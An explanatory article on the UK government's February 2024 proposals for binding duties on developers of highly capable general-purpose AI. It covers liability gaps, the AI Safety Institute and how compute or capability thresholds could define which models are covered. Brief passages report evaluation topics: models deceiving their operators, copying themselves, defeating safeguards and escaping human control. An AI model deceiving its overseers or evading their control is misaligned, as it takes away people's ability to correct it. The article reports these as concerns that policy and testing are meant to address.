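# The UK's February 2024 proposals for future binding rules on highly capable general-purpose AI

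## The February 2024 response and what led to it

On 6 February 2024 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a paper on how the United Kingdom should regulate artificial intelligence. Most of it concerned help for existing regulators dealing with AI in their own fields, from medicines to financial services. In about ten of its more than ninety pages, the government argued for the first time that the small number of companies building AI models that could do a very wide variety of tasks might eventually need binding legal duties of their own. It did not propose a law to impose those duties.

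The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) in reply to the people and organisations who had answered a consultation the year before. The white paper they had commented on has the same title, so the later document is called the February 2024 response here.

Much of the argument depends on who does what in making an AI product. Many products are built on a foundation model, a machine-learning model that has learned from very large amounts of data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind popular chatbots are familiar examples. The UK government used "developer" for anyone who designs, builds, trains or adapts AI models and applications, and "deployer" for anyone who supplies or uses an AI application to provide a service to an end user. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer. The company that trained the underlying model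 is a developer, and it is also a deployer if it runs its own chatbot.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had been making models more capable by using more compute, along with more data and better algorithms, so training compute was a possible way to decide which models the law should cover. The government had in mind what it called "highly capable general-purpose AI", roughly the foundation models that matched or exceeded the best of the day. In 2023, British officials had called these models "frontier AI".

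### The March 2023 white paper

A white paper sets out a British government's plans for a policy, often before it drafts a law. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It started from companies' complaints to officials that different regulators enforced a patchwork of legal requirements on AI for different purposes, and that the resulting uncertainty discouraged businesses from investing in the technology and customers from trusting it.

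The remedy was five principles for every sector. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be as transparent and explainable as their use requires, and they should treat people fairly. Someone should oversee them and be accountable for what they do. The fifth principle, "contestability and redress", means people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right. Existing regulators would interpret the principles and apply them within their own remits. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, later updated its guidance to explain what fairness requires of AI systems. The medicines regulator already had a programme on software and AI in medical devices.

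The reasoning behind this context-based approach is that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on how people use it. Donelan's foreword compared using a chatbot to summarise a long article with using the same technology to give medical advice. A rule written for the technology would treat both uses alike, whereas a health regulator can concentrate on the medical advice and leave the summaries alone.

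The UK government chose not to put the principles into law, at least at first. It argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It also ruled out a new AI regulator. A central team inside government would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators' remits and help regulators act consistently.

Ministers expected to legislate, when Parliament had time, to require regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. They said they would drop this duty if the system worked well without it. Nothing in the March 2023 plan would have placed a new legal obligation on companies that built AI models.

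### The consultation

The government invited comments for 12 weeks, until 21 June 2023. It asked 33 questions, 12 multiple-choice and 21 open. It received 409 written responses (232 through an online survey and 177 by email) and kept 359 after removing duplicates, blanks and spam. Officials also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings.

The largest group of written responses came from businesses, trade unions and trade associations, followed by individuals, and then by universities, research groups and think tanks. Several responses from the creative industries were identical or nearly identical, and dealt largely with copyright. The UK government reported strong support for the five principles but cautioned that the sample may not represent public opinion. That caution deserves some weight, because most people who answer a 33-question consultation on AI regulation have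 a professional interest in it.

Only three of the questions dealt directly with foundation models, but respondents expressed considerable concern about them. Many liked the general framework but thought that foundation models might need a separate approach, and officials recorded repeated calls for measures aimed at these models. By the time the government replied, almost eight months after the consultation closed, it had also turned its attention towards them.

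### Frontier AI and the Bletchley summit

On 26 October 2023 Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society in London, on the day the government published its analysis of the risks from advanced AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons and carry out cyber-attacks and fraud, and that in what he called the most unlikely but extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI altogether. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this last risk at present, and that some experts thought it would never arise.

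Sunak then said that the only people testing the safety of AI models were the companies that made them, that competition gave those companies a reason to hurry, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He gave a reason of principle, a presumption in favour of innovation, and a practical one, that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it does not yet fully understand. The state would therefore build the expertise to examine AI models itself. It had already put £100 million into a new body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute.

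The speech led up to the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of AI and the need to cooperate on frontier models.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Sunak's statement as chair of the session, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants agreed that developers and governments should work together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Governments would invest in their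 own ability to run such tests and would share the results where they safely could.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a landmark agreement, and it did give governments a part in a process that had belonged to the companies alone. Its wording was much looser than a contract's. Participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" responsibilities, and governments "planned" to act according to their circumstances. No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to hold one back if a test went badly. The agreement also gave each government a role in ensuring that outsiders tested models developed in its own country. Only Google DeepMind, of the ten companies, had its headquarters in Britain, so the UK would depend on the consent of firms based abroad for most of what it wanted to test. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime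 minister, said in remarks accompanying the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments were good but would not mean much without more accountability.

### The AI Safety Institute

The institute, usually known as AISI, opened on the summit's last day. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to research AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

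An evaluation here means a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. AISI's early plans were to test whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or obtain a weapon; whether it might cause wider social harm, for instance through manipulation or biased outputs; how easily an attacker could defeat its safeguards; and whether it had abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that might one day lead to humans losing control of it. The government said it was doing this work itself because outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models, and because tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

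AISI is not a regulator. The UK government stated at the outset that the institute would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told its members a week after the February 2024 response came out that the decision to release a model stays with the company that built it. If AISI's testers found a dangerous capability, they would raise it with the developer and the relevant parts of government, but they could not order the developer to fix it. They also could not demand access to a model, so the institute's work depended on leading companies' pledge to give it priority access.

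The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note that staff added to its *Fourth progress report*. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In August 2026 Sandle reported for Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were giving the institute models before release under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it still has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

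### What the government published in February 2024

The February 2024 response is a command paper (CP 1019). Donelan formally presented it to Parliament "by Command of His Majesty", as she had the white paper, and summarised it in a written statement the same day. The government uses a command paper of this kind to tell Parliament and the public what it thinks and intends. The paper changes nobody's legal obligations, and ministers can depart from it without repealing anything.

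The February 2024 response first said that the sector-based approach would continue. The five principles remained unchanged and without legal force, and the government kept the possible duty on regulators under review. It promised £10 million to help regulators build AI expertise, within a package of more than £100 million that went mostly to research. It also asked a number of regulators to publish, by 30 April 2024, their plans for dealing with AI. The government maintained that, for the large majority of AI systems, regulating particular uses was still more effective than regulating the technology.

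The second message made an exception to that rule. The government set out a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the small number of organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose AI, to hold them accountable for making it sufficiently safe. The only new statute under consideration in March 2023 would have bound regulators, whereas the one now under discussion would bind companies because of the kind of model they built, before anyone had put it to a particular use.

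Ministers wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", but they gave no date. In the UK, they would legislate when they were confident that it was right to do so, and they listed conditions to be met first. Donelan (2024) described the proposals to Parliament as "early thinking" and warned that legislating too soon could stifle innovation and burden businesses. In its press notice that day, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the government promised not to rush to legislate, then announced that it had "for the first time" set out its thinking on binding rules.

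The government's refusal to hurry into binding rules came from Sunak's October speech. The case for eventual duties on developers came from officials' analysis of the laws that already applied to AI. They had concluded that those laws tended to reach businesses that used a powerful model more easily than the company that made it.

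## Why existing law was thought to miss the developers

The UK government argued in February 2024 that its context-based approach could fail when one powerful model has many uses. Suppose a hospital and an employer both run automated processes on the same foundation model, and the model has a bias that neither can see or correct. Patients and job applicants may both suffer discrimination, and the officials who deal with these cases may not realise that they have the same cause.

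A model of this kind also fits poorly into the British system of regulators. Its developer may offer it directly to the public and license it to other companies for use in products that different regulators supervise, but no single regulator is responsible for the model itself. In February 2026 the UK still had at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

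Existing rules applied mostly to deployers, and many regulators could struggle to enforce them against the developers of the most powerful models. Yet a deployer may be badly placed to find a fault in a model, let alone fix it, because it normally had no say in the training data and cannot retrain the model.

The government concluded that the developers of highly capable general-purpose AI faced "the least clear legal responsibilities", even though their models presented some of the greatest potential risks. This gap arose partly because the models were general-purpose. An equally advanced model that worked only in biology, for example, would be more likely to fall within one regulator's remit, so the government left narrow models out of its proposals for the time being.

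The government presented much of this tentatively, writing that existing law "may not" deal with the risks effectively and calling its work an initial analysis. It used a hypothetical case to show the problem in practice.

### The rejected job applicant

In the UK government's hypothetical example, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd buys a tool that shortlists job applicants from their application forms. The seller, a British company called Quantum Talent Technologies, built the tool on an overseas company's powerful foundation model, which had been trained on biased historic employment data. The firm rejects Ms Smith, a clearly suitable applicant, without a satisfactory explanation. She brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation shows that the tool discriminates.

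Her simplest claim is against Count Your Pennies, the accountancy firm, because equality law tends to place liability on the organisation that used the tool. She could claim against Quantum only if it had acted as the firm's agent, as equality law defines the term, or had promised in a contract to comply with equality law. The government described no way for her to claim under equality law against the company that trained the model.

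Data protection law applies to a "data controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use people's personal data. Count Your Pennies is likely to be one, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could take action against it for handling Ms Smith's application unfairly or unlawfully. The foreign developer may have handled personal data too, if the old employment records identified people. The ICO might then be able to act against the developer, though the government did not explore this. Any such action would concern the people in those records, not what happened to Ms Smith. The government also warned that some laws apply only to organisations based in the UK.

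A negligence claim could in principle reach further up the supply chain, to the developer. Ms Smith would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused her a loss it could have foreseen. The government mentioned this possibility without assessing it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, gave a fuller answer in July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the taskforce by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind judges, but very few such cases have reached the courts.

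The taskforce thought the maker of a narrow tool might well owe a duty of care, according to *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's account of the statement. In its example, the maker of software that helps radiologists read scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that a radiologist would find hard to spot. Quantum is in a similar position, since it sold a tool for one purpose and could foresee who would suffer if the tool was biased.

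The taskforce thought a foundation model developer was unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model. Such a model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to prove that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. Its generality therefore helps protect the developer from claims, even though it also lets one flaw do damage in many places. Ms Smith's lawyers could reply that recruitment is an obvious use of AI, but they would be arguing a new point of law against a company abroad.

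The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. But according to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and only for death, injury or damage to private property. In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, announced that it would review how the Act treats pure software.

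So Count Your Pennies would probably have to pay, and then try to recover the money from Quantum. Its chances would depend on their contract, and Quantum's chances of recovering the money from the foreign developer would depend on another. A&O Shearman says companies like Quantum are in the "squeezed middle", because they may have to accept liability towards their customers that they cannot pass on to their suppliers. Meghan Higgins, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*, said that British courts are generally reluctant to interfere with terms that businesses have agreed, except in limited cases, such as when a significant inequality in bargaining power leads to unreasonable terms.

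The government thought this gave the company best able to remove the bias little legal reason to do so, and might lead businesses that fear paying for somebody else's mistake not to use AI at all. It repeated the point on 2 May 2024 in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'*, addressed to a House of Lords committee. By then it had engaged legal experts to review the question. According to Pinsent Masons, its early findings were that developers could be hard to hold to account for some of the risks their models create, and that businesses might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand.

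Deployers can still take precautions. Count Your Pennies could have compared the tool's shortlists with the application forms before relying on it. The taskforce thought that a professional who failed to check whether an AI system was suitable for a task would probably be in breach of duty. If the law moved all the liability to developers, employers would lose a good reason to make such checks. In a real case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot to a customer. The airline was the right party to hold liable because it had put the chatbot in front of its customers and could correct the chatbot's statements about its services.

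### Regulators that can already act

The UK government accepted that some regulators could enforce existing law against developers, and gave three examples in a footnote. In one, the ICO had used data protection law against organisations whose AI systems processed personal data. But the government described these organisations as "using" AI, so the example is better evidence of the ICO's power over deployers than over the companies that train foundation models.

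The government's next example was the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had noted in a review of foundation models that both developers and deployers must comply with competition and consumer law. The review made clear that these laws apply to developers, but the government cited no case in which the CMA had enforced them against one.

The medicines regulator has the strongest powers of the three. It can require a manufacturer to take an unsafe medical device off the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's foundation model may well count as a manufacturer, but the company that trained the model for general use would not ordinarily become one just because a customer used it for medical purposes.

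British law already applies to AI developers, who can face action for misusing personal data or misleading consumers. But none of these laws gives a developer a general duty to find out whether its foundation model is dangerous before releasing it, so these examples are weaker evidence against the government's claim that existing law leaves gaps.

A separate difficulty is that the most advanced models mostly come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes as outside the UK's jurisdiction. A new duty in British law would not solve this by itself. The government said it would consider whether binding requirements needed to apply to companies abroad.

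### What respondents said about legal responsibility

The consultation asked whether applying the five principles through existing law would allocate legal responsibility for AI fairly and effectively. Most respondents said it would not. Just under a third thought the government should clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, but respondents did not agree on who should be liable.

Around a quarter of respondents to a follow-up question about improvements wanted new legislation and regulatory powers. Some wanted every organisation to have a named person with legal responsibility for AI, similar to a data protection officer. A couple suggested licences or official approval before a system goes on sale.

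When officials asked about foundation models, nearly a quarter of respondents said these models make it hard to work out who is legally responsible for an outcome. They described hypothetical cases in which both the developer and a company further down the supply chain were at fault. They also said that the technology is opaque and that customers know much less about a model than its developer does. Other respondents noted that product safety and data protection laws already cover some of the risks, and asked the government not to duplicate them.

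These answers are good evidence that people who followed the subject were unhappy with the existing law, but weaker evidence for new duties on a handful of companies, because the main question covered every kind of AI and everyone in the supply chain. The government itself narrowed the focus by starting its work on legal responsibility with highly capable general-purpose AI.

### Whether the common law is enough

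The taskforce's overall conclusion in 2026 was that the common law, which judges develop case by case, can deal with liability for AI. This seems to contradict the government's conclusion. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, reports the taskforce's view in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* and thinks it shows that the courts can respond without "hasty or prescriptive legislation". For example, if a company failed to keep records that might have explained what its opaque system did, a judge can draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

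The taskforce, however, asked whether English law gives adequate redress to people harmed by AI, while the government also wanted the law to put responsibility on whoever could best prevent the harm. Ms Smith can get redress by suing the accountancy firm, but her claim would do little to make a foreign developer remove the bias from its model.

The law might still develop to cover developers. The taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing the harm people could do with it. The taskforce expected such cases to be rare, and compared the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because the misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences.

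The taskforce believes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the resulting harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce also expects courts to find it difficult to impose liability for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

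### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". It thought that large technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and money and are not in the best position to prevent harm. The inquiry, by a cross-party committee of both Houses of Parliament, began in July 2025 and drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions.

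The Joint Committee on Human Rights also observed, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, or to stop the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk. Compensation law can only indirectly influence what happens before anyone suffers harm.

Its central principle was that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm, which is almost exactly what the government had written in 2024. Technology companies accept a similar principle in general terms. When asked who should answer for harm from a chatbot's advice, a Microsoft executive said accountability belongs "where there's meaningful control", and a Meta executive agreed that courts would probably have to examine several companies' roles. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the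 UK* notes that neither proposed a specific legal framework.

The committee called for an AI Bill requiring everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system to carry out due diligence, meaning the checks and precautions needed to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. These duties would vary with each company's role and the gravity of the risk, and the committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for them. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. The Bill would ban some uses of AI, along with very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. A single independent regulator would enforce the law and could take systems off the market.

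Under such a law, if recruitment counted as high-risk, the developer of the model behind Ms Smith's rejection could have its own duty to look for discrimination. A regulator could enforce that duty without waiting for her to sue, if the law applied to companies abroad.

The committee's evidence supports duties on AI developers in general more than special duties on the most advanced developers. The harms it described include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, the profiling of prisoners, and facial recognition in public places. None of these requires a highly capable general-purpose model. The committee would therefore classify all AI systems by risk. The government in 2024 instead wanted to single out a few companies by how powerful and general their models were, so it needed a way to measure both.

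## Deciding which AI systems the rules would cover

The UK government's February 2024 response defined highly capable general-purpose AI as foundation models that can perform many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". A law using this definition would need a way to judge both how broad and how powerful a model is. The government suggested ways to measure power but only described breadth, saying that such models would generally range from novice to expert ability and that some would outperform humans at a range of tasks. It did not set a minimum number of tasks or subjects.

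In 2024 the unclear line between general-purpose and narrow AI hardly mattered, because the model behind a chatbot was easy to tell apart from one that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model trained mainly to write software but also able to answer legal questions would be harder to classify.

### What falls outside the definition

For the time being, the government left narrow models to existing regulators. These models are as advanced as the general-purpose ones but normally work in only one field. The government accepted that some might need their own rules if they had dangerous capabilities, and that their developers might get new duties later.

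Yet one of the government's examples of a dangerous system was a narrow model for drug discovery that somebody might misuse to create harmful compounds. The US executive order of October 2023, which made companies report their largest training runs, dealt with this problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

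The government also listed AI agents separately, describing them as systems that complete long tasks in many steps with tools such as a programming environment or the internet. This category overlaps with general-purpose AI, because a company can make an agent by giving a general-purpose model these tools. The government described the developers it had in mind as organisations that spend heavily on designing, building and pre-training the most capable foundation models. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.) A start-up that made an agent from a licensed model would therefore fall outside the rules, and any duty would rest with the company that trained the model.

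Ministers seem to have intended this, since they expected tests of powerful models to help with the risks of autonomous systems. But the start-up's tools might let the model do things its original developer never tested.

The government's wording was inconsistent about the underlying technology. It warned that highly capable AI could be built on something other than a foundation model, "both today and in the future", but its definition covered only foundation models. Read literally, the definition would exclude an equally powerful system of a different design. The definition of frontier AI used for the Bletchley summit avoided this problem by referring to AI models in general.

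### Keeping up with the frontier

The definition compares each model with the most capable one available, so its coverage changes whenever a company releases a better model. Read strictly, it would cover only the most capable model and any that equal it, but ministers plainly meant to cover several companies. The law would therefore need to set how far behind the best model another could be and still be covered, and the government did not suggest a margin.

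The number of models covered would depend on how far below the best model's score the rules reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, to place 179 models on a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 came top of the paper's list of notable models, with a score of 2.65. A margin of 0.2 would take in three other models on that list, all from OpenAI or xAI. A margin of 0.55, roughly the amount by which the best models improved in a year, would take in eight others, including two from Anthropic.

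The government also did not say whether a model stays covered once others surpass it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model when it came out in March 2023, but it scores only 1.60 on the same scale. GPT-4 would still be covered if "today" means the day of its release, but it would have dropped out long ago if "today" means the present day.

Letting old models drop out would keep the number of regulated models small and focus attention on those whose abilities people understand least. But a model that can help someone make a weapon keeps that ability after a rival releases a better one. If the developer has let anyone download the model, nobody can recall the copies. And a smaller company that builds an equally dangerous model a year later might never be covered.

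### Thresholds that can change

Ministers proposed "dynamic thresholds", legal cut-offs that could change quickly as AI advanced. The first thresholds could use forecasts of what models would be able to do. Those forecasts would rely on two proxies, training compute and capability benchmarking, which meant testing models in areas where the government thought high capability would bring high risk.

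The government wanted to use capabilities to decide which models to cover wherever possible. It turned to proxies such as training compute because developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it, and some controls might need to be in place before then. For example, a company that ought to protect a dangerous model from theft needs good security while it is still training the model. The company cannot test the finished model yet, but it knows roughly how much compute the training will use because it has to plan and pay for it.

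The 2023 consultation asked only whether measuring compute was "a potential tool that could be considered" in governing foundation models, and even so the response was lukewarm. Half of respondents thought compute was an inadequate proxy for deciding which models should face requirements, and many of them argued that any threshold would soon be out of date. Nearly half somewhat agreed that measuring compute would be useful, and suggested using it alongside other measures. Someone could hold both views, thinking compute a poor test on its own but still wanting it as a first filter.

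The government replied that "limited and careful use of proxies" might be necessary. It said compute and benchmarking together could predict capabilities reasonably well, at least for now, but gave no figures to support this. Ropes & Gray's *UK government develops its AI regulation framework*, a law firm's summary, points out that the government gave no specific threshold for either.

The government also did not say who would change a threshold, or how often. Parliament could let a minister change it by regulations, which is usually much quicker than passing another Act. The minister would then have considerable power over which companies the law covers.

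### Counting a model's operations

Anyone who knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on can estimate its training compute. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are pieces of text, often shorter than a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total.

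Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many. But this is only 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and in SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency from frontier developers. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have reached 10²⁵ operations at about 4.1 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ at about 41 trillion.

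The formula is an approximation. Some models use only part of the network for each token, so the calculation should count only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out any training after the main run, which SB 53 includes in its total.

For general-purpose models, the UK and EU approaches are closer than Ropes & Gray suggests when it contrasts the UK's sorting of AI systems by capability with the EU's sorting by risk. The EU's extra duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is very close to the British definition. A model above the EU's compute threshold is only presumed to qualify, and the company can argue that it should not. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new Act. The EU therefore already had much of what British ministers were considering, including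 a way to correct for cases where compute is a poor proxy for capability.

### How a fixed compute line would have aged

The respondents who expected compute thresholds to go out of date were largely right. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, gives data on how Anthropic trains its Claude models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss models that were among the best in the world when Anthropic released them.

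It might still cover Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the data. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that Anthropic was speaking of "most" of its models, so the largest could have used more.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.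 A company has little selfish reason to ask for that, so the recommendation deserves more weight than ordinary lobbying.

The same difference in efficiency makes compute an unfair test between companies. If two developers build equally capable models, a compute threshold may cover only the model that took more operations to train. Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check because AI companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, so a law that relied on it would need to make them disclose it.

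Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assumed that a model's capability, *C*, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability extra compute brings, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data to train models of different sizes. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

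Suppose the UK had set a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in its February 2024 response, and that this sixfold annual rate then held for models of every size until early December 2026, 34 months later. Training would have become about 160 times more efficient. A developer could then match the capability of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 6 × 10²³, less than 1% of the threshold.

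This result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Estimates differed widely between the three Llama families, and the full range of estimates ran from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis in Ho and colleagues | Operations needed in December 2026 to match a 10²⁶ model from February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate | 10²⁶ |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 models | 2 × 10²⁴ |
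| 6-fold | Central estimate | 6 × 10²³ |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 models | 2 × 10²² |
| 50-fold | Highest estimate | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The assumption that the rate is the same at every scale is also doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, one method makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times more efficient at 10²⁵. If much of the progress comes from such methods, developers working far below the threshold would gain less than the calculation suggests, and a fixed threshold would stay useful for longer.

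However, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation can give a developer a capable model for relatively little compute of its own. Anyone drafting a compute threshold would have to decide whether to also count the operations used to train the stronger model.

Compute still matters. By the same estimates, better algorithms would add about 0.3 to a model's score each year if compute stayed the same, but the best models were improving by 0.55 a year. The rest came from other causes, including larger training runs.

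A compute threshold set in 2024 would have needed to change, as ministers expected, but they did not say whether it should rise or fall. The government's definition implies that the aim was to cover the few models at the frontier. In that case, the threshold should rise as leading companies use more compute, or it will gradually cover many unremarkable models. But the government's concern about risk implies that the aim was to cover models that could do serious harm. A single threshold cannot also serve that aim, because it would have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

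Ministers said they might need "a range of thresholds". LawAI, a legal research organisation, supports a similar idea in its comments on a draft report about frontier models in California. It argues that different AI policies should have different criteria for what they cover, since a policy on discrimination concerns different systems and companies from one on cybersecurity.

### Testing capabilities directly

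A capability test measures what a model can do, however little its developer spent on training. It can also measure something much closer to the danger that worries the government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

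A developer can run such a test only once it has a model, which is too late for precautions that should be in place during training. Simpler benchmarks are quicker, but Ho and colleagues say that within years or even months most become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

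A single overall score would not be enough either. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted, and several did worse than predicted on one involving images. A model with an unremarkable overall score could still be very good at finding security flaws, so the government was sensible to propose tests in particular areas of risk.

Test results also depend on the instructions the model receives, the software around it and how much computing it can use to work out an answer. A developer that wants to avoid new duties therefore has a reason to test less thoroughly. The inadequate testing would become apparent if other testers, or criminals, later got the model to do something its developer had reported it could not do.

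The government planned to forecast capabilities, but its forecasts would soon have been too low. Ho and colleagues found that the best models began to improve nearly twice as fast around April 2024, two months after the government published its response. A forecast made that September from the earlier trend would still have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The exact date of the change is uncertain, and in simulations with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

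AI companies have recently discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which is available earlier than the results of full capability tests. Kaplan describes it as a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, which helps to forecast how strong the model will be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models' behaviour.

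Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A legal threshold based on loss alone could therefore miss a model that became dangerous during that stage.

### Looking at the size of the developer

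Lawmakers could also use size to decide which companies to cover. Revenue and research spending are easier to check than training compute, because companies already keep accounts. A size test would also spare start-ups, addressing the UK government's worry about creating barriers for new companies. The government did not propose such a test in 2024, but it described the developers it had in mind as organisations that invest large amounts of resource, which suggests a similar approach.

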